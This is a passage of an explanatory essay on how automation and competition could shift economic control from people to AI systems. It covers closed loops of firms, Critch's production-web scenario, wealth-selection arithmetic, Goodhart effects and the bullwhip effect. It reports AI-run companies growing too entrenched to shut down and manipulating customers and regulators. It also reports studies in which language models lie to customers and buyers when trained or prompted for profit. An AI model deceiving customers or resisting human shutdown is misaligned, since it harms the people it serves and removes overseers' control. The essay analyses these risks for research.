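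Mining is a smaller obstacle. Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper on average, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need more than three times as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper. But mining makes up only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the recoverable reserves. An economy that switched to solar and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

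Chips are more contentious. A commenter on Part 1 thought that cutting-edge chip factories might well be the main bottleneck, because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for slow construction by starting more factories. He added that he hadn't investigated the matter in detail, and that one of his larger industries could contain a hidden bottleneck. His caution is justified, because the technicians in the invented example stopped growth at 200 robots however little they were paid. A specialised machine that only a few people know how to build could do the same, even if it made up a tiny share of recorded purchases.

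### Who would want a closed loop

Alexander doubted that a closed loop of companies selling only to each other would form, mainly because the first companies had to sell to people and later ones had to sell to companies that already did. A very rich person could pay for such a loop, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

This explains how companies start, but they can change customers later. Suppose people buy the 40% of steel and robots that the two companies don't need for themselves, then lose their incomes and stop buying. The companies can use that 40% to expand, and they will earn 67% a period on it. This is one way a closed loop could form by accident, a possibility Alexander allowed.

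Alexander also acknowledged that people might deliberately create entities with preferences of their own, such as an automated charity with a built-in preference for mathematics research. He wasn't much worried, since a charity with 0.1% of the money would have only 0.1% of the influence. But that share could grow. At Binder's growth rates, an entity that reinvested everything would double its wealth every year, while people who consumed half of their output would double theirs every 20 months. Starting from 0.1%, the entity would own half of all wealth after about 25 years. A charity that spent its money on mathematicians would grow more slowly. Alexander also worried that a company separated from people by a hundred layers of other companies might end up serving no human need.

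In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), the economist Robert Murphy objected that Alexander had overlooked the ore, pointing out that robots can't multiply without human approval if humans own the raw materials. This objection is stronger than it may look, because two companies that sell only to each other earn no money from anyone else and so can't go on paying a human mine owner. They must either own the mine already or make something that she, or somebody she buys from, wants. If they do the latter, they are no longer trading only with each other. But an owner who sells the mine outright gives up this protection for a single payment, and she may not know what the buyer will eventually do with it.

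A loop would not need many backers either. In a simple model in Part 2, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its own earnings. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

### Owners who do not consume

Those investors are human, so an economy that follows their wishes may still serve people. In the comments on Part 1, a reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that nobody needs to buy anything, just as a player who builds automated factories on an alien planet in a game doesn't need the local wildlife as customers. People might also use the output for arms races or to remake the world to suit a religion. The first reader thought these were special cases rather than the normal course of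 economic growth.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy in which the owners want nothing more once they each have ten fish and ten coconuts, or 200 units altogether. Their machines could produce 10,000 units, but the remaining capacity stands idle because nobody else has money to buy, so automation makes output fall. A closed loop that keeps growing therefore needs owners who want something besides consumption, or no owners who can stop it.

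Reinvestment counts as human demand if somebody can take the proceeds out and might someday do so. A woman who reinvests everything in the steel and robot companies for ten periods and then retires has only postponed her demand. The companies will be 165 times as large, and she can live on 40% of their output from then on. A government that builds weapons because it fears its neighbour is also pursuing something people want, even if both countries would be better off without the weapons. But a fund whose charter requires it to reinvest everything forever isn't meeting anyone's demand, even if its founder was human, because nobody can spend the money.

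An owner might be able to withdraw money from her companies but never do so. In each period she gains by waiting, because whatever she leaves in will be worth 67% more in the next one. If she always reasons this way, she will never consume anything, which is the worst possible result for her as a consumer. She still has control, because she can change her mind later. But her companies would buy the same inputs and grow at the same rate as a closed loop with no owner, so no one could distinguish the two from production statistics alone.

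Even an owner who would like to spend more may feel she can't afford to. Binder compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

### What would happen to wages

Wages have risen so much since the Industrial Revolution because labour has been scarce. Anton Korinek's essay *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains that before industrialisation, land was the valuable resource and labour was cheap. Industrialisation made machines easy to multiply while the supply of workers stayed limited, and living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. If machines can do everything workers do, labour is no longer scarce.

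If a worker in the steel and robot example can do exactly what a robot does, no company will pay him more than the 1.5 units of steel that a robot costs. His pay could stay at that level forever, but after ten periods the economy would be 165 times as large and his share of it would be tiny.

Robin Hanson published a model in 2001 in which wages first rise and then fall. While computers do only some jobs, better computers make the remaining human workers more productive. Once computers take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computers get cheaper. Philip Trammell and Korinek reviewed the literature in 2023 and found that in models where machines can substitute for people, growth typically speeds up and labour's share of income shrinks. According to Part 1, the growth rates in both works are in line with Binder's.

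In 2025, Pascual Restrepo reached a less bleak result for wages. In his model, people may keep some work that isn't essential to growth, and their pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That wage could be comfortable if computing power is very productive. But labour's share of income still approaches zero, so people would depend on ownership or the state for most of what they consume.

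Korinek had already considered the extreme case in two sets of lecture slides. *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) claims to demonstrate that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. It compares two extremes in a world where some resource, such as land, is in fixed supply. At one extreme, machines receive only what they need to keep running, and people receive their wages plus all the rent on the land. Korinek suggests thinking of this as a world in which humans own everything, including the machines. At the other, machines produce solely for machines, and the economy functions just as well.

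## How competition moves decisions and wealth from people to AI systems

An economy could move from one of Korinek's extremes to the other without changing its factories. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) argued that ordinary competition between companies could take an economy out of human control entirely. He argued this mostly through a story he called the *production web*.

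### The production web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, work routines and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle quarrels for them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

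The most automated companies close deals faster and can handle more of them at once, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities partner with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from other companies. One of them adapts the management software to do engineering, including improving that software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

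At first people do very well, because the web of companies sells them goods at very low prices. The companies switch to digital currencies when human-run banks become too slow for them, and regulators lose track of the money. Each company behaves roughly as if its goal were to produce as much as possible in its industry, but its real objective lies in a huge set of parameters that nobody can read. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the web is serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

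Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the web of companies for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The web uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

The first half of this scenario is Alexander's battery company on a larger scale. The second half requires two things besides competition. First, the web must have stopped needing customers, as the steel and robot companies did once they formed a closed loop, because a company that sells cheap goods to billions of people has a good reason to keep them alive. Second, owners and boards who suspect that something is wrong must fail to act while they still can. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this second step, arguing that AI systems that obeyed the owners and boards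 would help them prevent the ending.

### Different actors, same direction

Critch retold the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Coding assistants spread first, companies use them to build negotiating software, and management software comes later.

In another scenario, some banks automate and keep up with the web's companies, which therefore go on using ordinary money. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But a few countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or fall behind. When citizens ask for the web to be shut down, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

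The fastest version involves decentralised autonomous organisations, businesses that exist as software and have no managers, like the investment fund in Alexander's essay. A company that wants people to use its new digital currency publishes free bargaining software, and developers use it to create these organisations. There are five after a month and dozens after two. Within a year, one is building 100,000 free houses a day, and many homeowners have received cars or yachts so that they won't press for regulation. In the second year, factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth.

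Critch calls what these versions have in common a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may even be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers.

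Critch describes the competitive pressure to produce in the production web as a control loop, like a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. If a company rehires its human managers, its costs rise and its deals slow down, so it loses orders until it automates again or shrinks. The same pressure acts on a slow bank or a country with strict rules. The loop doesn't determine who automates first, but it keeps pushing production towards whatever is faster, and in his stories AI systems are faster than people.

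Critch warns against treating the process as an agent. The thermostat comparison is useful because it suggests a different remedy. If someone repairs or shuts down one dangerous company, competitors take over its business and the competitive pressure continues. He therefore wants to reduce that pressure, as well as give individual AI systems strong preferences against harming people. He concedes that more work is needed to determine how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

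The four stories share an author, so their similar endings aren't evidence that real economies would end the same way. Competition forces companies to hand decisions to AI systems only if they lose a lot by keeping people in charge, and the stories assume that they do. The version with decentralised organisations is the least convincing example, because competition explains only part of what happens. Its organisations also secretly run news sites to manipulate companies, and armed drones visit heads of state to secure their agreement to a treaty, which is close to an AI takeover.

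### Four incentives to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to hand work and decisions to AI, starting with competitive pressure. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, managing supplies and responding to the market. A firm that insists on human approval would then miss opportunities, as well as having to pay the salaries of the people who give it. For example, if a supplier's software offers a price for only ten seconds, a purchasing manager who needs an hour to think can't accept it.

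AI labour is also cheap to copy. A company that wants a thousand human engineers has to find a thousand people, each of whom took years to train. A company with one good AI engineer only needs enough computers to run a thousand copies of it, day and night. Investors who want fast growth therefore have a reason to choose the company that doesn't need to recruit.

Regulation and taxes add to the difference. Employers have to meet minimum wages and safety standards, and governments collect taxes and social contributions on wages. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems faced few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker would do a job for $40,000 in take-home pay, but taxes and contributions raise her employer's cost to $60,000. The employer would then choose an AI system that costs $55,000, even though the worker would be cheaper without those taxes and contributions. This incentive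 to automate is the easiest to change, since a government could tax wages less or machines more.

The paper calls the remaining incentive *anticipatory disinvestment*. A student who expects software to replace translators within five years won't train as one, and an agency that expects the same will stop hiring beginners. The resulting shortage of translators gives everyone another reason to use software. This can start before the software is any good, because it depends only on what people expect. It could also make automation hard to reverse, since a company that regretted automating might find nobody who still knew how to do the work.

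### How much companies have delegated

All four incentives lead firms to delegate decisions and tasks, but delegating doesn't transfer ownership. People can let software make every decision in a company and still own the company, collect its profits and switch the software off.

The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs has gone unusually far in handing business decisions to AI. In spring 2026 it opened a shop, Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It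 predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, puts early sales at about $2,000 and spending on stock at roughly $15,000.

Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Andon Labs was running shops and cafés without human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, while others handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. People still do the physical work, and the company has built in protections for them. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), the founders said they want to learn how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. Because the shop exists for research, it doesn't have to make money. It shows that an agent can do a manager's job, if imperfectly, but Luna, the shop's agent, didn't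 get the job through competition and has so far faced little competition that could remove it.

Most American businesses have delegated far less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of all firms, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, used AI for any purpose from December 2025 to May 2026. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which draws on the same survey, shows a similar pattern in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI.

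It is harder to say how fast these numbers are rising. At the start of 2025, only about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, so some of the apparent growth since then comes from the new wording.

Other surveys give very different answers. A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that 78% of American firms used some form of AI, according to a Japanese-language summary in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The Census Bureau's figure for the same months was 18%. The two surveys reached different kinds of firms and asked different questions, so a headline adoption rate is very weak evidence of who is making the decisions.

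*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and that AI had led to job losses in 2% of firms. Among users, 45% applied it to strategy and business development, the kind of decision that Drexler expected senior people to keep. That figure doesn't distinguish between software that sets a strategy and a manager who asks a chatbot for ideas, though the second is surely more common. In the survey of 6,000 firms, executives averaged an hour and a half of AI use a week. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only 6% of the small-business workers who use AI use it to automate work with minimal human involvement.

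Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents beyond pilots, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Yet only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The share who had predicted job cuts a year earlier was also about double the share who now reported them.

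Flat profits are weak evidence that competition isn't yet forcing companies to automate. When all the companies in a competitive industry cut their costs, they soon have to cut their prices too, so customers get the savings and profits stay where they were. A company that refused to automate would still lose money. Better evidence comes from the four-country survey, in which 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. If AI hasn't made most firms more productive, those that do without it can't have fallen far behind. Large companies seem to be adopting agents mainly because of what they expect the agents to do later.

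### Which firms survive

Ownership could also shift without anyone deciding to hand it over. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) points out that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its motives and even if it was just lucky.

He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the people on that road are still driving. They look far-sighted, but none of them knew where the petrol was. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, different people will keep driving, although nobody has changed their route. In the same way, AI-run firms could come to dominate an economy without trying to, if they happened to be the kind of firm that stays in profit.

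Alchian's condition requires a firm only to do well enough against its actual competitors, not to make the largest possible profit. The head of the tenth battery company can keep her inventor as long as buyers will pay a price that covers his salary.

There are early signs that firms using AI grow faster. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 57% of small and medium-sized businesses whose revenue rose in 2025 used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those whose revenue stayed flat. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the growth, but if the pattern continues, firms that use AI will make up more of the economy whatever the cause. The cause still matters to an owner who would rather not use AI, because she loses nothing by refusing if growing firms simply have more money to spend on new tools.

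Later economists found that survival and service to owners can conflict. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms with uncertain profits. A firm that does the best it can for its owners pays out any reserves above a certain level as dividends, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more of its money is more likely to survive. Over a long enough period, this favours firms that pay their owners less than the owners would choose.

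### Which investors grow rich

Investors face a similar kind of selection. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders each save a fraction of their wealth and divide those savings among assets whose returns depend on chance. If only one trader both saves at least as large a share as anyone else and divides her savings according to the true probabilities, she eventually owns everything.

A small invented example shows why. Six years in ten are dry and four are wet, and investors can buy claims that pay out in one kind of year or the other. An automated fund knows the odds and puts 60% of its money on dry years. Maria thinks the odds are even and puts 50% on each. After a dry year, the fund's wealth relative to hers is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times what it was. After a wet year, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 times what it was. The prices of the claims cancel out because both investors pay the same ones. Over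 a typical decade, the fund's relative wealth grows by a factor of

1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

The example so far assumes that Maria and the fund reinvest everything. If Maria instead spends 3% of her wealth each year and the fund spends nothing, the fund's wealth grows 66% relative to hers each decade, rather than 22%. If the fund pays out 3% a year and she spends nothing, its wealth shrinks about 10% relative to hers each decade, because the difference in spending outweighs its better forecasting.

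Maria could also rent the fund's forecasting software, so that neither had an advantage in skill. But she can't match a fund that never spends anything without giving up whatever she wanted the money for. AI investors would therefore be most dangerous to human wealth if they had no beneficiaries to pay, even if their forecasts were no better than anyone else's.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies with *complete markets*, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Whether someone's wealth lasts in these economies depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their taste for risk. The conclusion can fail in real markets, which are incomplete. Wildly optimistic investors may bid up prices so far that sensible people prefer to spend their money now, which leaves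 the optimists with the wealth. An AI fund with inaccurate beliefs could in principle accumulate wealth this way.

### From a thousandth of the wealth to half

An entity that started with 0.1% of all wealth, like the charity in *Ascended Economy?*, and reinvested everything it earned would own half of all wealth in about 25 years at Binder's growth rates. This would take longer at slower, more familiar growth rates.

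Suppose everyone earns 10% a year. The entity reinvests all of it, while people spend half of what they earn, so that their wealth grows at 5%. Together they start with 999 times as much as the entity. It draws level with them after

ln 999 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 148 years.

If the entity grew at 50% a year and everyone else at 30%, this would take about 48 years. The time depends on the ratio of the two growth factors, so taxes and payout rules matter only if they change that ratio.

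| | Entity's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years until the entity draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10% | 5% | 148 |
| 30% tax on everybody's returns | 7% | 2% | 144 |
| 30% tax on the entity's returns only | 7% | 5% | 366 |
| Entity must pay out 5% of its wealth each year | 4.5% | 5% | Never |

An equal tax on everybody doesn't help if people keep spending the same fraction of their wealth. The table leaves out what the government does with the revenue. If it gave the money to people, they would keep more of their lead, but while the entity is small, nearly all of the tax would come from people anyway. A tax on the entity alone delays the entity by two centuries. A compulsory payout works best because it removes the entity's one advantage, that it doesn't spend.

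Ownership law could be just as effective. If the law dissolved every such fund after 80 years and gave its assets to people, the entity would own only about 4% of all wealth by then. A law could also require every company and fund to have human owners. Their wealth would then belong to people by definition, although the owners might never withdraw any of it.

The 148-year figure is unreliable as a forecast because few investments keep returning 10% a year for that long, which would multiply the money more than a million times. Tax law rarely stays the same for even 15 years, and a government that saw a fund without owners acquiring a tenth of the country would have decades to act. The faster cases are more worrying, partly because politics doesn't speed up with the economy. For now, the calculation also depends on an entity that the law allows to hold wealth for nobody's benefit. Luna isn't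 such an entity, because its founders supplied the money.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Owners who prefer to keep people in charge can do so if it doesn't cost them too much. They still had plenty of freedom to do this in 2026. About four in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used no AI, and these firms were still in business. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs limited their organisations' use of AI, an obstacle that cheaper AI would remove.

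Some customers will also pay for human work. PYMNTS found that 23% of small and medium-sized businesses had gained customers who wanted a person to do the job. But frequent AI users in the same survey estimated that they were losing 7% of their revenue because customers used AI instead of hiring them. A preference for people can protect a portrait painter or a therapist, but it is less likely to protect a battery company's purchasing department, which its customers never see.

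Critch's argument concerns companies or countries that show restraint on their own. In his stories, they lose business to less careful competitors. He doesn't claim that competition always lowers standards or that every robust process is harmful. He notes that industries differ and cites research on races to the top, in which companies compete to be safer.

An example with two rival firms and invented profits illustrates the difficulty. If both keep their human managers, each earns $10 million. If both automate, they cut prices to compete and each earns $8 million. If only one automates, it earns $14 million and the other earns $3 million. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by automating, so both automate and earn $8 million, less than the $10 million they would each have earned by keeping their managers. If a firm that kept its managers while its rival automated earned $9 million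 instead of $3 million, it would do better by keeping them. How hard it is to refuse to automate depends on that profit, which will differ between industries and change as AI improves.

The two firms could try to escape this pressure by agreeing to keep their managers. This approach follows from Critch's restaurant example, in which the whole group is easier to stop than one member. But their customers would pay higher prices, and a competition authority that judges agreements by their effect on consumers might well treat this one as a cartel. Firms that wanted to slow down together would probably need a government to permit or require it.

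## How errors grow along chains of firms and suppliers

Firms that compete for customers also depend on one another for supplies, and small errors can grow as they pass from firm to firm. Alexander worried that in a chain of a hundred companies, each with aims slightly different from those of the company it sells to, the aims of a mine at the far end could be "really really skew". His example was a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure which human's needs the platforms would serve.

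### A hundred layers

Suppose every company in the chain gives each possible plan a score, and its scores have a correlation of 99% with those of the company it sells to. (At 100% the two sets of scores would move in perfect step, and at 0% they would have nothing to do with each other.) If each company's errors are independent of all the others, the correlations multiply. After a hundred layers,

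0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the mine's scores have a correlation of 37% with what people want. If neighbouring companies agree at 95% instead, less than 1% remains.

A correlation of 37% still does people some good. If the mine's chosen plan beats the average by a certain margin on the mine's scale, people can expect it to beat the average by 37% of that margin on theirs. At a correlation under 1%, they can expect a plan barely better than one chosen at random.

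Independent errors partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. Suppose every company cares slightly too much about price and slightly too little about durability. If each layer adds this error, at the same size as before, the correlation falls to about 4% after a hundred layers, even though every company still agrees with its own customer at 99% or better.

Both calculations assume that nobody corrects errors along the way, but real buyers do. A battery maker that needs copper of a certain purity can test what it receives and send back bad batches, even if the mine doesn't share its idea of a good battery. A driver whose battery dies after a year buys a different brand next time, and every firm in that chain loses some business. If such corrections remove the accumulated error every ten layers, the correlation never falls below about 90%. Short chains also lose little, since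 five layers at 99% each keep about 95%.

Rejection corrects only the faults that customers can notice and care about. The driver will notice a dead battery but probably not a river that the mine has poisoned. A closed loop has no final customer to reject anything.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Companies may err in the same direction because they all judge results by proxies, such as profit or a test score. *Goodhart's law*, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, a car company might choose its batteries with a one-hour test. At first the test works, because batteries that do well for an hour usually do well for years. Once suppliers design for the test, some will find batteries that excel for an hour and fade within months. A genetic algorithm that tries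 a million designs is more likely to find such a battery than an engineer who tries ten.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what this means for pay. For example, a worker might be able to spend each hour either making more parts or making better ones. Her employer can count the parts but can't observe their quality. If both kinds of work tire her equally, she will spend every hour on whichever pays more, so even a small bonus per part draws all her effort away from quality. The employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the parts are easy to count exactly. This works only if she will do some work without a bonus, as many people will.

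Companies in a market don't earn a fixed wage. An AI-run firm doesn't get tired, but its budget is limited, so spending on things customers can't see leaves less for things they can. Some human managers spend the money anyway because they would be ashamed not to, which is one of the motives that disappeared from Alexander's battery company.

Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how AI could make this problem much worse. Under the heading "You get what you measure", it compares goals that are easy to pursue by trial and error with goals that aren't. Persuading someone is easier to learn than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning works by trial and error, so Christiano expects it to increase people's power to reach measurable goals faster than their power to reach the others. For a while,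 profits would still roughly track what companies do for people. Later, more and more of their profits would come from manipulating customers and regulators, while investors saw excellent figures on paper. People would keep correcting the worst problems with new rules and measures, but AI systems would learn to satisfy those too, and human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over events.

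One critic objected that firms which chase a number often lose, and that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. Christiano answered that long-term profit and survival are easy to measure too, and that successful firms use short-term measures because these lead to the long-term ones. The objection seems right about harm that a firm does to itself, which eventually shows up in its accounts, but it doesn't address harm to other people, which may never appear there. Christiano also thought researchers would most likely find ways to train AI for goals that are hard to measure, and said his essay was about what would happen if they failed.

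### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a small version of this problem. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the preferred versions. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

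They compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the variant that included readers' reasons. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

| Model and task | Gain in wins | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
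|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both kinds of training, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

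The effect is less dramatic than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the 14% rise amounts to only about one more misleading pitch in every 300. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved. Competitive success can't explain that result, so training on winning texts may make a model less accurate even when it doesn't help the model win.

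*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a stronger link between profit and dishonesty in an experiment where language models haggled over groceries. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a maximum. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible, with no reward for deception. Trained buyers got much lower prices and trained sellers much higher ones, but both became less honest. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness), honesty fell by about 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. One group of trained sellers raised the average price above the buyers' maximum. When one model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, leaving buyers and sellers together worse off than before training. The experiment used a single small model, and another AI scored its honesty.

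*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It tested 18 models as customer-service agents in 112 cases, for example where a company would rather not pay a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was entitled to, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. They then told it what the company preferred, without telling it to lie. On average, models made false claims to about a quarter of the customers who were owed something. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the time, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never, and GPT-5.5 never. Training small models to be honest reduced lying, and training them to favour the company did not significantly increase it.

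A company that wants an honest AI salesperson can therefore choose one, but it might lose business by doing so. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that AI agents bidding against each other for work began to deceive without instructions, and that those given explicit permission to deceive lied more without winning more. In one group of strong models, agents with permission won 66% of the time and agents without it won 80%. Past a certain point, more dishonesty doesn't seem to help agents win work, but these results don't show whether a little dishonesty works better than none.

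Buyers can limit dishonesty only if they check what sellers tell them. The customer-service test also varied how much a simulated customer trusted the agent at the start. Distrustful customers caught about 72% of the lies told by the models that lied most, while trusting customers caught 32%. A run of good service could therefore make buyers more trusting and weaken the check that stops errors from accumulating.

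False claims can also pass from one firm to the next. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements that someone could have checked. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email when its stock was low or after it had received one itself. But these emails became less common over time, and more capable agents were neither more nor less likely to send them. One person checked the classifications, and the market contained no human traders.

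### Orders that swing more at every step

Chains of firms can also become unstable even when every firm is honest and wants exactly what its customer wants. A small change in what shoppers buy tends to produce a larger change in what shops order from wholesalers, and a still larger change in what wholesalers order from factories. Economists call this the *bullwhip effect*, because a small movement of the wrist makes the far end of a whip swing widely.

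Suppose a shop sells 100 crates of beer in a typical week. Deliveries take two weeks, and the shop forecasts its sales by averaging the last five weeks. One week it sells 110 crates. The average rises from 100 to 102, so the shop wants 4 extra crates to cover the two weeks before a delivery arrives. It also has to replace the 10 extra crates it sold, so it orders 14 more than usual. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the shop orders 4 fewer than usual. The wholesaler sees only these orders, which vary more than the shop's sales did.

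Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi turned this reasoning into a formula in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). If deliveries take L periods and the shop averages its last p periods of sales, then

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. This form of the formula assumes that sales vary at random around a steady level and that a shop can return unwanted stock for free, which real shops usually can't do. With L = 2 and p = 5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, matching 1.4² + 0.4² from the example, so the variance at least doubles with each tier. If a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory all forecast in the same way from the orders they receive, the variance after four tiers is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20 times that of the shop's sales. The typical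 swing (the square root of the variance) is then about four and a half times as large.

Sharing information helps but doesn't solve the problem. If all four firms can see what shoppers buy, none has to forecast from another's distorted orders. But each firm still has to allow for all the delivery delays between itself and the shopper, which add up to eight periods for the factory. Putting L = 8 into the formula gives 9.32, so the variance is still about nine times as large. In a 2006 experiment with people by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock levels along a chain also reduced the bullwhip effect without eliminating it.

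The formula also suggests how automation could make supply chains more or less stable. Software that reacts strongly to the latest data raises the risk of large swings. If each firm averages only its last two periods instead of five, the variance multiplies by at least 5 at each tier and by at least 625 over four tiers. With a twenty-period average, the four-tier minimum is only slightly more than 2. Faster delivery also helps. Cutting the delay from two periods to one, with a five-period average, lowers the four-tier minimum from about 20 to about 5.

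### AI agents in the Beer Game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order. They can't talk to one another, only the shop sees what customers buy, and deliveries usually take two weeks. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill, and their shared goal is to keep the whole chain's costs low.

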